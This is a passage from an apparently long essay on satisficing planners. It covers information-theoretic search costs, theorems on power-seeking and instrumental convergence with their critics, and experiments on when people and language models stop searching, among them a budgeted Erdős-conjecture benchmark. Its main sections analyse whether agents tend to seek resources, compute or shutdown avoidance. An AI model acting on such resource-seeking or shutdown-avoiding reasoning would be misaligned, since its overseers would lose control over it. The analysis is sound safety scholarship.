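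The result also depends on the options staying the same. Zhang, Zhu and Xie (2026), in *On the Peril of (Even a Little) Nonstationarity in Satisficing Regret Minimization*, prove that if the payoffs change even once, at a time the agent doesn't know, no method can in general keep the total below a fixed amount. The total grows with the logarithm of the time worked, multiplied by the number of periods between changes. Roughly speaking, an agent that works longer has more chances of a false alarm, so it must wait for stronger evidence before abandoning an option, and a real change then does more damage. The growth is slow, since going from a thousand days to a million only doubles the logarithm. However, the total stays bounded if one option is always good enough and no good option ever turns bad.

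*Satisficing Regret Minimization in Bandits with Knapsacks* (2026) extends the problem to options that use up limited budgets. One of its upper bounds on the shortfall rises with the length of the work divided by the smallest budget. This suggests a reason for a satisficer to want a bigger budget, but an upper bound can't establish that the agent would do better with one.

### The least information a choice requires

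Counting trials measures information by the effort needed to get it. We can also measure how many bits of information the agent needs, regardless of how it gets them. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

Russo and Van Roy developed this approach in *Satisficing in Time-Sensitive Bandit Learning* (2018) because popular learning algorithms do badly when there are very many options. Thompson sampling, for example, tries each option with the probability that it is the best, given the results so far. With thousands of options, a better one almost certainly exists among those it hasn't tried, so it keeps trying new ones. Their satisficing version tries each option with the probability that it is the first good enough one. In a model with unlimited options, where each step counts 1% less than the one before, ordinary Thompson sampling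 loses about 50 units of reward compared with always choosing the best option, while the satisficing version loses at most 10.

In another simulation, a website chose among 400 advertisements with known features. Over the first 50 periods, the satisficing version of Thompson sampling earned an average of 1.21 per period, against 0.67 for the ordinary version. A satisficing version that ignored the features earned 0.79. Much of the gain therefore came from using results on one advertisement to judge similar ones.

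To measure the information a satisficer needs, Russo and Van Roy borrow from rate-distortion theory, which engineers use to work out how far they can compress a message if the receiver tolerates some error. Let θ stand for everything the agent doesn't know and A for its choice. The least information it needs is

R(D) = the minimum of I(A; θ), over all ways of choosing A whose average loss is at most D

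where the loss is how far the choice falls short of the best one, and I(A; θ), the mutual information, is the number of bits about the world on which the choice depends. R(D) never rises as the tolerated loss D grows.

If each of 1,000 schedules is equally likely to be the best, identifying the best one takes log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits of information. Now suppose that 100 of them, scattered at random, are acceptable, and the agent will take any of these. Knowing which schedules are acceptable narrows the choice from 1,000 equally likely options to 100, so choosing an acceptable one takes log₂ 1,000 − log₂ 100 = log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. In general, if a fraction p of plans is acceptable, choosing one of them takes log₂(1/p) bits, which is 1 bit when half of all plans are acceptable and about 20 bits when one in a million is.

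Here the loss is 1 for an unacceptable schedule and 0 for an acceptable one. An agent that tolerates a 5% chance of an unacceptable schedule needs 2.9 bits, and one that tolerates a 50% chance needs 0.7. An agent that has to succeed only 10% of the time needs no information, because it could do that well by picking at random. Finding the *first* acceptable schedule on the list takes more information, about 4.7 bits by Russo and Van Roy's formula.

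These figures assume that somebody has decided how much loss to tolerate. Arumugam and Van Roy (2021), in *Deciding What to Learn*, let the agent work out its own target instead. At each step it looks for the target with the lowest value of

(bits needed to identify the target) + β × (average squared shortfall from the best option)

The designer sets only β, which is how much a shortfall matters compared with a bit of information. When β is low, the agent settles for something easy to learn, and as β rises, its target approaches the best option. The agent recalculates the target after every observation, counting only the bits it doesn't yet have, so the target can become more demanding as the agent learns. This makes the agent more like the optimiser at the ticket machine than a plan satisficer.

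### Why a few bits can take many observations

Identifying the one acceptable plan among a million takes about twenty bits of information, less than it takes to store three letters of ordinary computer text. An agent that tests the plans one at a time will need about half a million tests on average, because it expects each test to fail and learns almost nothing when it does. If it could ask whether the acceptable plan is in the first half of the list, and keep halving the remaining plans this way, twenty answers would be enough.

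Russo and Van Roy make the same point about their own theory. A learner has to uncover each bit by trying things, and some bits take far more trying than others, whereas in communication all bits are equally hard to send. In their model with noisy payoffs and unlimited options, the number of bits needed grows only with the logarithm of 1/p, while their bound on the agent's loss per bit grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. They also construct cases where no method does much better.

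Noise widens the difference. In the example where half of all plans work, an agent that tolerates a 5% error rate needs only about 0.7 bits of information. Each test supplies at most 0.28 bits, so no method could average fewer than 2.6 tests. The agent averaged 6.5, partly because much of what it learned was about plans it then dropped.

This matters for the claim about convergence because it affects what an agent short of information has reason to want. The agent may do better with a well-chosen question than with a large amount of data. For example, if it asks a dispatcher and learns that the bridge is shut until noon, that one answer can rule out most of a million schedules.

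### Fixed options and honest tests

Most of these results assume that the options don't change while the agent learns about them. Arumugam and Van Roy also assume that actions have no delayed consequences, so a bad delivery day can't affect the next day by driving away a customer. If actions do have delayed consequences and the agent sees only part of its situation, the problem becomes partially observed, which makes planning very hard.

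The models also assume that the feedback is honest. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the test in the first example is rigged and passes every plan. One pass then makes the agent 75% sure of a plan, two make it 83% sure and three 84%. Further passes make it *less* sure, because a longer run of passes is stronger evidence that the test is rigged, so passes alone will never bring it to 95%. A single fail would help, since it would prove that the test isn't rigged. Otherwise the agent needs another source of information, as it did when all its checks relied on one map.

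A plan satisficer needs its level as a number. If it is told to find something "good compared with what is possible", it must try every option to learn what is possible. *Satisficing as competitive Bayesian weighting* (2026) notes that satisficing becomes the same as optimising when the level is so high that only the best option reaches it.

### When no option reaches the level

Satisficing regret is of little use as a measure when no option reaches the level. The total then rises at every step whatever the agent does, so the only way to compare two methods is by how steeply their totals rise.

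If no option is good enough, what the agent does next depends on its algorithm. SELECT has no rule for stopping the search. Its cautious estimate for any option eventually falls below the required level, and it then starts another, longer round. In this case SELECT does about as well as the ordinary learning algorithm inside it, which looks for the best option, so an agent designed to settle for good enough behaves much like a maximiser. Feng and colleagues count SELECT's performance here as an advantage.

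Li and Cheung's agent can answer "None", but to be sure, it has to rule out every option separately. If all 1,000 options are 0.1 below the level, this takes about 200,000 · ln(1/δ) trials, a thousand times as many as confirming one option that is 0.1 above it. An agent may therefore need far more information to prove that no acceptable plan exists than to confirm that a plan is acceptable. It doesn't need this extra information if its owners will accept "I haven't found one yet" as an answer.

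## Theorems about power-seeking and their critics

The convergence claim covers a wide range of goals, and several researchers have tried to prove results that hold for most goals. Their theorems are about power or resources in general, and most assume an agent that maximises. For planners that settle for good-enough plans, it matters whether a theorem covers such agents and whether its result bears on compute.

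### Taking from regions the agent doesn't care about

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, divide the universe into regions. At each step, the agent divides its resources among the regions and takes an action in each. The resources it puts into a region determine which actions it can take there, and actions can use up resources or produce new ones. The agent scores the final state of each region and follows the strategy with the highest total score.

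The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a series of actions in one region that returns everything the agent puts in, plus something extra. Building solar panels is an example, because they eventually supply more energy than it took to make them. If the agent doesn't care what happens in a region, and the resources from a cheap lunch there would let it do better elsewhere than it could without them, then every optimal strategy takes something from that region. A further theorem covers an agent that does care about the region but has less at stake there than it could gain elsewhere.

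Suppose the delivery agent wants as many parcels as possible to arrive on time. It can deliver 188 of 200 on time with its own vans, or 194 if it also borrows a nearby bakery's vans. Every optimal strategy uses the bakery's vans if the agent doesn't care about the bakery, or cares about it less than about six more on-time deliveries.

A toy example called the Bit Universe makes it easy to compare this agent with a satisficer. Each region is a row of bits, and each bit is 0, 1 or X (spoiled). The agent can burn a 0 or a 1, which permanently turns it into an X and yields one unit of energy, and it can spend one unit to flip a 0 to a 1. Suppose it values only the 1s in its home region, which starts with twelve 1s and eight 0s. A maximiser burns eight bits in a neighbouring region and flips all eight 0s at home, for a total of twenty 1s. An agent that needs only sixteen can burn four of the 0s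 at home to flip the other four. An agent that needs seventeen has to burn at least two bits in the neighbouring region.

The theorems cover only the maximiser. The agent that needs sixteen could still burn neighbouring bits, since it doesn't care about them, but the theorems give no reason to expect that it will. Benson-Tilsen and Soares briefly mention satisficing and doubt that it is safe, because one sure way to meet a standard is to build a powerful sub-agent to do the job.

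This model handles resources like vans well but not computers, because its agent always follows the best strategy, as if it had already found it. More processing power therefore couldn't improve its plan. Benson-Tilsen and Soares suggest representing computing resources by letting the agent act only once every hundred steps until it acquires them, and more often afterward. They call this sort of solution somewhat ad hoc, and the agent still never has to search for a plan. They also write that a version of the model for agents with limited reasoning might reveal new convergent goals, such as acquiring computing power and information about logical truths that are hard to compute. They therefore leave the claim about planners to future research.

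In *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad (2024) objects that the results depend on how much the agent cares about each region, which is up to its designers. If the firm gave the bakery a high enough weight, the agent would move resources into it instead. Thorstad accepts that an agent will strip a region it cares nothing about, but finds this no more surprising than his own treatment of coffee beans. The model partly answers his objection, because an agent that cares about a region still rearranges it to raise its own score. The firm would therefore have to describe a good state of the bakery correctly.

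### Satisficers at a fork in the road

Alexander Turner, an AI researcher, has proved a result that does cover satisficers. He and several colleagues had already shown that, for optimal agents in a standard model of sequential choice, most goals favour actions that keep more options open. (The lookup-table objection to P₂B relies on this theorem.) Turner later found that the argument hardly depends on optimality and requires only what he calls retargetability, which means that changing the agent's goal can redirect it to a different outcome.

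Suppose an agent comes to a fork. The left road leads only to town A, while the right road leads to a junction where the agent can go on to B, C or D. The agent gives the towns four different scores and picks at random among those that reach its aspiration level. There are 24 ways to assign the same four scores to the towns. If two of the scores are high enough:

- In 12 assignments, A has one of the low scores, so the agent certainly goes right.
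- In the other 12, A and one other town are acceptable, so the agent is equally likely to go left or right.

Averaged over all 24 assignments, the agent goes right three times in four, whether one, two, three or all four towns are acceptable. With only one acceptable town, it goes left in 6 assignments and right in 18, as a maximiser would. With two or more, no assignment makes it more likely to go left than right.

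The theorem requires a symmetry between the options. Swapping A with any one of B, C or D turns the outcomes of the left road into part of the outcomes of the right road, so the right road contains three "copies" of the left. The agent's rule must also be symmetrical, so that if two outcomes exchange scores, they exchange their chances of selection, though a somewhat weaker condition is enough. The agent must also be at least as likely to choose from a set of outcomes as from any part of that set. Under these conditions, at least three times as many assignments favour the right road as favour the left. The result holds for any rule that depends only on expected utility, including one that picks the worst outcome.

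"Most goals" here means most ways of assigning a fixed set of scores to a fixed set of outcomes, not most of the goals people would give an AI system. For the delivery agent, nearly all the reassignments describe goals that no firm would set, such as delivering as many parcels as possible to the wrong house.

### Options and the plans an agent can find

The satisficer in Turner's theorem chooses as though it knew every possible outcome and how to reach it. Suppose a million delivery schedules are physically possible, but the agent's server has time to examine only a thousand. All million count as options in the theorem because the agent's vans could drive any of them. A second server would let the agent find more of these schedules, but it would not increase the number of options.

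Turner suggests including limited agents by counting only the outcomes an agent knows how to bring about. Compute can then add options. But even if an agent tends to keep more options open, concluding that it wants more compute requires another premise. Acquiring the compute must enlarge the set of outcomes the agent knows how to bring about, and the larger set must contain relabelled copies of the old one, even after allowing for whatever the agent gave up to get the compute.

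The premise is easy to satisfy if the second server is free and available at once. If the agent has to rent it, every schedule it finds afterwards includes the rental fee and may start late. The theorem can still apply, but only because it counts goals that reward a late start alongside goals that penalise one. If every goal the firm might set penalises lateness, we can no longer swap the scores freely, and we can't infer anything about those goals from the count.

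An agent's search order also matters. A plan satisficer that examines the towns in random order and stops at the first acceptable one behaves like Turner's. Suppose instead that it keeps the same standard but always looks at A first, perhaps because A is nearest. With two acceptable towns, it goes left in 12 of the 24 assignments and right in the other 12, so it no longer tends to prefer the road with more outcomes. With three, it goes left in 18, so the tendency reverses. A satisficer with little compute has good reason to start with simple or familiar plans, many of which will use only what it already has.

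Options and planning are connected, as Turner illustrates with the video game Pac-Man. A player that moves at random soon gets eaten. A player that picks a final state at random and steers towards it will usually have to survive the first level, because most final states come after it. Only the player that steers shows any convergence, and steering requires planning. The theorem assumes that the agent can do this planning, however much computation it takes.

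### Counting goals that nobody would set

Thorstad questions whether the count of reassignments predicts what an agent will do. An agent at the fork acts on the one set of scores it has, so the other 23 possible sets make no difference to its behaviour. They matter only if its designers or its training could easily have given it one of them by mistake, and he thinks this needs an argument. He compares the agent to someone who could help, insult, mug or murder an old lady. Most reassignments of moral value among these acts favour harming her, but we don't conclude that a moderately decent person probably will.

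Turner partly answers this by treating the count as a measure of how easily a goal can go wrong, since for every assignment that turns out well for people there may be a great many that don't. He also proposes training agents in simulated environments with many different rewards to test whether changing the reward changes their behaviour. If it reliably does, most rewards in the set will tend to produce agents that head for the larger set of outcomes. A similar test for compute could let agents buy processing time during training and vary the tasks that earn a reward. The test would at least use a set of goals that somebody had chosen instead of an imagined one.

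Thorstad points out that even for optimal agents, Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown but only conjecture that the agents will accumulate resources. A demand for compute would be a special case of that conjecture.

Thorstad also uses the theorem's counting argument against it. In Turner's models, shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere, so under most goals the agent avoids it. Suppose designers replace it with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states that the agent can never leave, where it does things like count sheep. By the same counting, under most goals the agent now goes to Dreamland. The argument should also apply to compute. If staying on one server gives the agent a million ways to count sheep, and taking a second server means giving them up, then under most goals the agent will stay on one server.

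A defender could say that a sophisticated agent would see that the different ways of counting sheep are much alike. That is reasonable, but then we can't predict the agent's choice from the number of states without also knowing how the agent values them. The defender could instead accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers would have a simple way to keep agents from taking more compute.

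### When information or compute widens the choice

We don't need to count relabelled copies if one option includes everything another offers. Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* takes this approach. In the simplest of his definitions, an agent has more power if it can choose from a larger set of lotteries, which are probability distributions over final outcomes.

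Information fits this definition well. Suppose a bridge has a 90% chance of being open. Crossing it delivers the parcels on time if it is open and late if it is shut, while a detour has a 60% chance of delivering them on time either way. Without checking the bridge, the agent can set the chance of punctual delivery anywhere from 60% to 90%, by picking one route or choosing between them at random. If it checks first, it can raise the chance to 96% by crossing when the bridge is open and taking the detour when it is shut, or lower it to 54% by doing the opposite. The check widens the range at both ends, so even an agent that wanted the parcels to be late would gain from it.

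Tarsney considers an expected-utility maximiser whose goals are drawn at random, without favouring any outcome. He proves that this agent is more likely than not to choose an option that strictly includes the alternative. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, as in the bridge example, the agent is practically certain to choose it. A plan satisficer needs the check if its standard is 95% but not if it is 85%, because the bridge route meets the lower standard without it.

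The argument is weaker for compute. Tarsney lists compute among the all-purpose resources that might help with any goal, but he calls the connection more tenuous because supposing that a resource helps with *every* goal takes a good deal of idealisation. He also counts improvements in thinking as information gathering, since they let an agent learn more from evidence it already has. His argument therefore comes close to the claim about planners, but it covers only free information, and computation takes time and processing power.

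Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that a larger menu takes longer to choose from, so it can be rational to prefer a curated list. This objection applies to compute more directly than to any other resource. The delivery agent needs hardly any compute to pick one of ten schedules that the dispatcher knows are good, but it needs much more to pick from a million unsorted ones. An agent that is short of compute can therefore have a reason to want fewer options, and a theorem that treats choosing as effortless does not account for this.

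Gallow also objects that if "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends without any downside, then power is useful only in the trivial sense that birthday candles are useful if having them has no downside. Tarsney replies that an elementary result can still be informative, because it implies that some agents will take risks to get into a stronger position. In the bridge example, a maximiser that wants punctual parcels should check the bridge even if there is a 6% chance that checking will ruin the delivery.

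Gallow thinks the bias may run against cognitive enhancement. When he draws an agent's desires at random and gives it at least three options, it is somewhat more likely to choose acts with predictable results. An act that could lead to any of a hundred outcomes has an expected value close to the average, while an act with one certain outcome can be very good or very bad, so the certain act is more often the best option. An agent that enhances its own mind can't tell what it will choose afterwards, so the results of enhancement seem less predictable. This argument applies better to an agent that rewrites its own mind than to one that rents a second server to run the same program for longer.

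Gallow finds a bias towards choices that allow more choices later. Suppose an agent is offered five different prizes, one a day, and can either take each day's prize or wait for the next. If its desires are random, it takes the first prize only one time in five. But this bias isn't a tendency to acquire anything. Gallow notes that it would also favour Russian roulette over a safe option if surviving each round brought another choice about whether to play.

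Most real choices involve giving something up, so neither option includes the other. Tarsney proves that in such cases the options often can't be ranked by power without knowing something about the agent's final goals. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and the agent can choose a veto or a boost. The veto rules out one outcome and leaves the other nine equally likely. The boost makes one outcome three times as likely as each of the others, which gives it a 25% chance. An agent that only wants to avoid one disaster should take the veto, which eliminates that risk, whereas the boost would leave an 8% chance of disaster. An agent that wants one particular outcome should take the boost, because the veto would give it only an 11% chance of success.

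A planner may face much the same choice between information and compute. A report on the bridge might rule out the one disastrous schedule, while a second server might improve the odds of finding one of the few excellent ones. The report would be more useful to an agent with a low aspiration level, and the server to an agent with a high one. We would have to know an agent's goal and aspiration level to predict which it would try to get. Tarsney expects his results to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, which almost any maximiser would find attractive and which is far more than a second server would provide.

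### More compute than what?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that a reason to acquire resources is always a reason to acquire them rather than take some particular alternative. He arrives at this view by asking what it means for an action to promote a goal. The natural answer is that the action makes success more likely, but this requires an alternative to compare it with. If the comparison is always with doing nothing, doing nothing can never promote a goal, even for a job applicant who will be hired only if they do nothing.

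Almost any agent has a reason to acquire an extreme amount of resources rather than none. Sharadin doesn't find this alarming, because agents will rarely have to choose between the two. A reason to acquire an extreme amount rather than a *moderate* amount would be alarming, but many goals don't provide one. If he wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now, he is as likely to succeed with $1 as with $1 million.

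Similarly, nearly every planner has a reason to prefer ten minutes on a server to no computer at all. It has a reason to prefer a second server to those ten minutes only if the second server would improve its chances. Sharadin suggests that a guaranteed basic income could keep agents from having to choose between extreme resources and none. The equivalent for planners would be a compute budget large enough for the tasks they receive.

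This argument is less convincing for a bounded-goal maximiser, which could use the million dollars to guard against a sudden rise in the price of gum. Sharadin thinks such reasons are probably very weak, so even a small drawback could outweigh them. For a plan satisficer, it is hard to know what counts as a moderate amount. If only one schedule in a million is acceptable, an amount that looks generous may still be far too small. The agent would then have a reason to prefer a second server to its ten minutes, but might have a better reason to ask for a later deadline.

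## Experiments on when people and AI models stop searching

How much a plan satisficer searches depends on what changes its aspiration level. If the level rises whenever search gets easier, the agent behaves much like an optimiser. Economists have estimated these levels in people by observing their choices. Experiments with AI models have instead mostly measured how much a model gains from an amount of search that someone else has set.

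### Choosing from a list of sums

In *Search and Satisficing*, Caplin, Dean and Martin (2011) asked New York University students to pick one dollar amount from a list of 10, 20 or 40 options. Each amount was written in words as a sum with three or seven additions and subtractions, so working out an option's value took effort. The students knew that the average option was worth about $4 and that higher values were steadily rarer. The experimenters paid them the value of their choice in two randomly selected rounds.

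In the plain version, 22 students made 657 choices with no time limit. They missed the best option nearly 38% of the time, which cost them $3.12 a round on average. A student might have missed it by stopping early, or by looking at every sum and getting some wrong. A second version, with 76 students and 1,066 lists, made it possible to distinguish these cases. The computer recorded each student's provisional choice for up to two minutes and paid out the option selected at a randomly chosen moment. This gave students a reason to keep the best option they had found selected, so the recordings show which option they had each time they continued or stopped searching.

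For 68 of the 76 students, the recordings were consistent with looking at one option at a time and almost always switching from a lower value to a higher one. Caplin and colleagues then estimated one aspiration level for each kind of list. These levels correctly described about 86% of decisions to stop or continue when the sums were simpler and 78% when they were harder, compared with 50% for guessing. A rule of searching for a fixed time fit the data poorly, because students who found a high value first stopped quickly, while those who kept switching took much longer. Arithmetic errors couldn't explain the results either. They would have had to be huge, and even then students would have missed the best option less often than they did.

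| Options on the list | Estimated level, three operations | Estimated level, seven operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $9.54 | $6.36 |
| 20 | $11.18 | $9.95 |
| 40 | $15.54 | $10.84 |

The students' levels fell when searching took more effort, by about as much as an optimiser's would. By Ferguson's rule, an optimiser sets its level L where the next option's average excess over L equals the cost of examining it. For these values the average excess is 4e^(−L/4) dollars, so multiplying the cost by r should lower the level by 4 ln r dollars. That is about $3.40 if a sum with seven operations takes 7/3 as much effort as one with three. The estimated levels fell by $3.18, $1.23 and $4.70, an average of $3.04. The assumption about effort is crude, but the students clearly didn't have a fixed standard that ignored the effort of searching.

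The students also raised their level when the list was longer, although the optimal level is the same because the next sum is worth just as much on a list of 40 as on a list of 10. They may have judged options by what the whole list was likely to contain. For simple sums, their level was $9.54 on the list of 10 and $15.54 on the list of 40. About 9% of values should exceed the first and about 2% the second, so either list would contain roughly one acceptable option. Caplin and colleagues suggest that the students brought a habit from everyday life, where people learn how good the options are by looking at more of them.

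A planner with this habit would search more when compute got cheaper or when it had more candidates to choose from. With unlimited simple sums to draw from, reaching a level of $9.54 takes about 11 draws on average, and reaching $15.54 takes about 49. A longer list of candidates alone could therefore more than quadruple the planner's search.

About half of the students searched from the top of the screen to the bottom, and they did worse when the best option was near the bottom. In another experiment, the sums on each list varied in difficulty, and the 21 students tended to look at the simpler sums first. This fits the earlier suggestion that a satisficer with little compute has reason to start with simple plans.

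Other experiments are more mixed on how often people satisfice. Reutskaja, Nagel and colleagues (2011) tracked people's eyes as they chose under time pressure and found that they stopped searching by a rule that combined features of satisficing and optimal search. Sandorf, Campbell and Chorus (2022), in *A simple satisficing model*, describe earlier work in which two of them compared people's survey answers with 944 possible satisficing rules and found that only a minority of people followed one. That analysis had to assume that people read the options from left to right, whereas Caplin and colleagues could see each change of mind.

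### Paying to ask a question

Caplin and colleagues had to infer the students' levels from their behaviour. In a theory by the economist Charles Manski, the chooser names the level. The chooser knows the lowest and highest possible payoffs, L and U, but not how likely the values in between are. They can take an option without searching, pay a fee K to learn which option is best, or pay a smaller fee k each time to find out whether any option reaches a named level.

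Manski's chooser minimises its maximum regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best possible outcome. When asking questions is the right strategy, it should set each level halfway between the current bounds and ask at most log₂((U − L)/k) questions, rounded down, where U and L are the initial upper and lower bounds on payoffs and k is the cost of each question. With payoffs from 1 to 100, the limit is 3 questions if each costs 10 and 6 if each costs 1. The cost changes this limit but not the first level, which is 50.5 in both cases.

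Researchers at the University of York tested this on 48 people, who each faced 100 problems with five hidden payoffs. Their choices among the three strategies matched the theory in 56% of cases. They took a payoff without searching further about half the time, while the theory recommended this in only 17.5% of problems. When they asked questions, they usually asked fewer than the theory recommended. The levels they named were fairly close to the midpoint but leaned towards the upper bound.

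These people also earned more on average than they would have by following the theory, so stopping early wasn't obviously a mistake. The theory guards against the worst case, which may not have been their aim. Permana (2018), in *Explaining Satisficing Through Risk Aversion*, reanalysed the data and found that people's aspiration levels fitted better if they were maximising expected utility and thought all payoffs equally likely. They also seemed to enjoy taking risks. An aspiration level that looks like satisficing can therefore be part of an optimiser's strategy, as it was at the ticket machine. Every problem had five payoffs, so the experiment doesn't show whether levels change with set size, and the analysis compared people's levels with the bounds instead of with the fee.

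### Trying the same problem many times

The simplest way for an AI model to search is to attempt the same problem repeatedly. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) gave language models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem and counted how many problems they solved at least once. On a collection of real software bugs, one model fixed 15.9% with one attempt and 56% with 250. Although this model was weaker than GPT-4o, five of its attempts fixed more of the bugs than one attempt by GPT-4o, for less than a third of the price.

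The gain depends on having a way to recognise a good attempt. Software has tests and formal proofs have proof checkers, but the study's maths word problems had no automatic checker. A small model produced at least one right answer for 82.9% of the problems with 100 attempts at each, and for 98.4% with 10,000. But the best of the usual methods for picking an answer, such as a majority vote, picked a right one for only 40.5% of problems with 100 attempts and 41.4% with 10,000. Almost all of the extra search was wasted because there was no reliable way to identify the right answers.

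If one attempt at a problem succeeds with probability p, then k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. When p is 5%, 100 attempts leave a 0.6% chance of failure and 200 leave about 0.0035%. But when Brown and colleagues averaged over many problems, the failure rate fell far more slowly. It roughly followed a power law, falling in proportion to k^(−b) for some constant b.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, explained this by how p varies between problems. Suppose p is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The average chance of failing all k attempts is the integral of (1 − p)^k from 0 to 1, which is 1/(k + 1). That is about 1% after 100 attempts and about 0.5% after 200. The model soon solves the easy problems, so the unsolved ones increasingly have a tiny p. Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128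 maths problems and found exponential improvement on each problem but a power law for the average. They also proved that a power law with exponent b appears when the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1) and, under mild conditions, only then.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) points out that under a power law, each further improvement takes more attempts than the last. Halving the failure rate multiplies the number of attempts by 2^(1/b), which is 2 when b is 1 and 4 when b is a half. For a single problem with a known p, halving the failure rate always takes the same number of extra attempts.

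The same mathematics applies to a planner that has one task and doesn't know p, the chance that an attempt succeeds. If every value of p from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at the start, then after k failures the next attempt has a 1/(k + 2) chance of success. An optimiser that pays 1% of the prize for each attempt should therefore give up after about 100 failures. If attempts become a hundred times cheaper, it should give up after about 10,000. Its average number of attempts rises only from about 5 to about 10, because it usually succeeds early. Most of the extra demand for compute comes from the few tasks that turn out to be very hard. For a plan satisficer that can't give up, the average number of attempts is infinite.

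Several papers from 2026 question how far researchers can project these curves. *When More Sampling Hurts* shows that the formula 1 − (1 − p)^k overstates success when attempts resemble one another, as they might if a model kept misreading a question the same way. It also notes that a model can't solve some problems however often it tries. According to *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026), an evaluation with n attempts per problem can't by itself determine the success rate for more than n attempts. For example, if p is one in a thousand, a model has a 90% chance of failing 100 times in a row. The problem would then look identical to an impossible one, although the model would almost certainly solve it in 10,000 attempts.

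An agent with many problems and one budget, unlike an agent with only one task, can also leave a hard problem and use its attempts on others. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) proposes a method that reallocates attempts this way to solve more problems for the same money.

### When more search makes the choice worse

Making more attempts can lower a planner's accuracy when its scorer is unreliable. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, study a planner that makes n attempts and picks the one with the highest score. Their analysis shows that accuracy can rise at first and then fall towards zero as n grows. If scores are bell-shaped, this happens when right answers score higher on average but wrong answers' scores vary more, because a few of the thousands of wrong answers will score very high by luck.

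Suppose half of all attempts are right. Scores for right answers average 1.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and scores for wrong answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1.5. The highest-scoring answer is right about 76% of the time with 10 attempts, but only about 27% of the time with 10,000. A planner that picks the highest-scoring answer would therefore do much worse if it used all the compute it could get than if it stopped after 10 attempts.

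A satisficer that accepts the first answer with a score above 2 would be right 77% of the time and need five attempts on average. More available compute wouldn't change either figure. If its owners raised the level to 6, it would need about 57,000 attempts on average and be right 10% of the time. A fixed level therefore keeps a planner from searching too much only if the level is low enough for the scorer to be reliable.

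Yano and colleagues propose an early-stopping rule that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. The planner fits two bell curves to the scores it has seen, treats the higher one as the scores of correct answers, and stops when it estimates that more attempts would do harm. They report that experiments with artificial data and real scoring models were consistent with the theory.

### A fixed budget for open problems

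Minsky's machine would take over the world's computers to settle the Riemann hypothesis. A recent test gave AI agents the same kind of goal, but with a spending limit. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős had posed or popularised, all unsolved in August 2026. An agent must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Any valid proof gets full credit, so an agent gains nothing by finding a better one.

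Each of five models made one attempt at each conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two, at costs of $218 and $247. The other four models solved none. Epoch AI then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, using larger budgets and various set-ups, and solved three more.

| | Two solved under the fixed budget | Five solved across all attempts |
|---|---|---|
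| Share of the 68 conjectures | 3% | 7% |
| Total cost for GPT-6 Astra | roughly $20,000 | over $220,000 |
| Average cost per conjecture solved | about $10,000 | over $44,000 |

About $200,000 of extra spending therefore produced three more solutions. This is not a reliable estimate of what the next solution would cost, because some of the money went on solving the same conjectures again. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* lists the costs of all fourteen successful attempts, which total about $4,600. Nearly 98% of the money went on failed attempts.

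Outcomes varied between conjectures much as the explanation of the power law predicts. The model solved one conjecture in all six attempts and another in all four, while 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures all failed. The average chance of success in those 172 attempts was probably below 2%. The evidence about any single conjecture is much weaker, because each of the 56 received an average of only about three attempts. Even with a 50% chance of success per attempt, the model would fail three times in a row one time in eight.

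Effort was a poor guide to difficulty, even for a single conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved one conjecture in all six attempts, at costs ranging from $47 to $271. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) examines whether an agent that has not yet succeeded should continue or start again, and cites evidence from other researchers that long single attempts can do worse than several separate ones, partly because they explore less. For this conjecture, starting again at $100 would have been more expensive. Running each attempt to the end cost $159 on average. If the agent had restarted whenever it reached $100, only a third of its attempts would have succeeded, and each solution would have cost about $266, including the failed attempts. Six attempts are too few to support a general rule.

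The standard of proof also affects the cost. For an earlier Erdős problem, an OpenAI model produced an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language, but a later translation into Lean took 1.2 million lines of code. Writing out every step can take far more work than finding the idea, so an agent with a good argument may run out of money before meeting the standard.

The test also gives some evidence of how an agent uses a stated budget. GPT-6 Astra had a tool that reported how much it had left, but OpenAI hadn't yet published the model's prices, so the tool used those of an older model. When the agent had spent $300, the tool showed about $160. Adamczewski and Bloom corrected the results, which removed a third solution that had cost $405. They say that the model paced its work by the tool and might have behaved differently if the tool had shown the true figure. Such pacing is desirable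 in an agent told to stay within a budget, but it also means that a faulty meter can make an agent overspend without seeking more. There was no comparison run with a correct meter, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The September results describe one model under one set of limits. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), the benchmark's results page, lists 17 of the 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs.

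### Who decided to stop

In most of these AI experiments, the model didn't choose how long to search. Brown and colleagues set the number of attempts. In the Erdős test, a program kept the agent working until it produced a valid proof or reached a limit, so the agent couldn't decide that a conjecture wasn't worth another $100. The program would have kept a satisficer working even if it would have given up at $50, and would have stopped a bounded-goal maximiser as soon as its proof passed, even if it would have gone on checking the proof forever. When the agent stopped therefore doesn't show whether it was persistent or satisfied.

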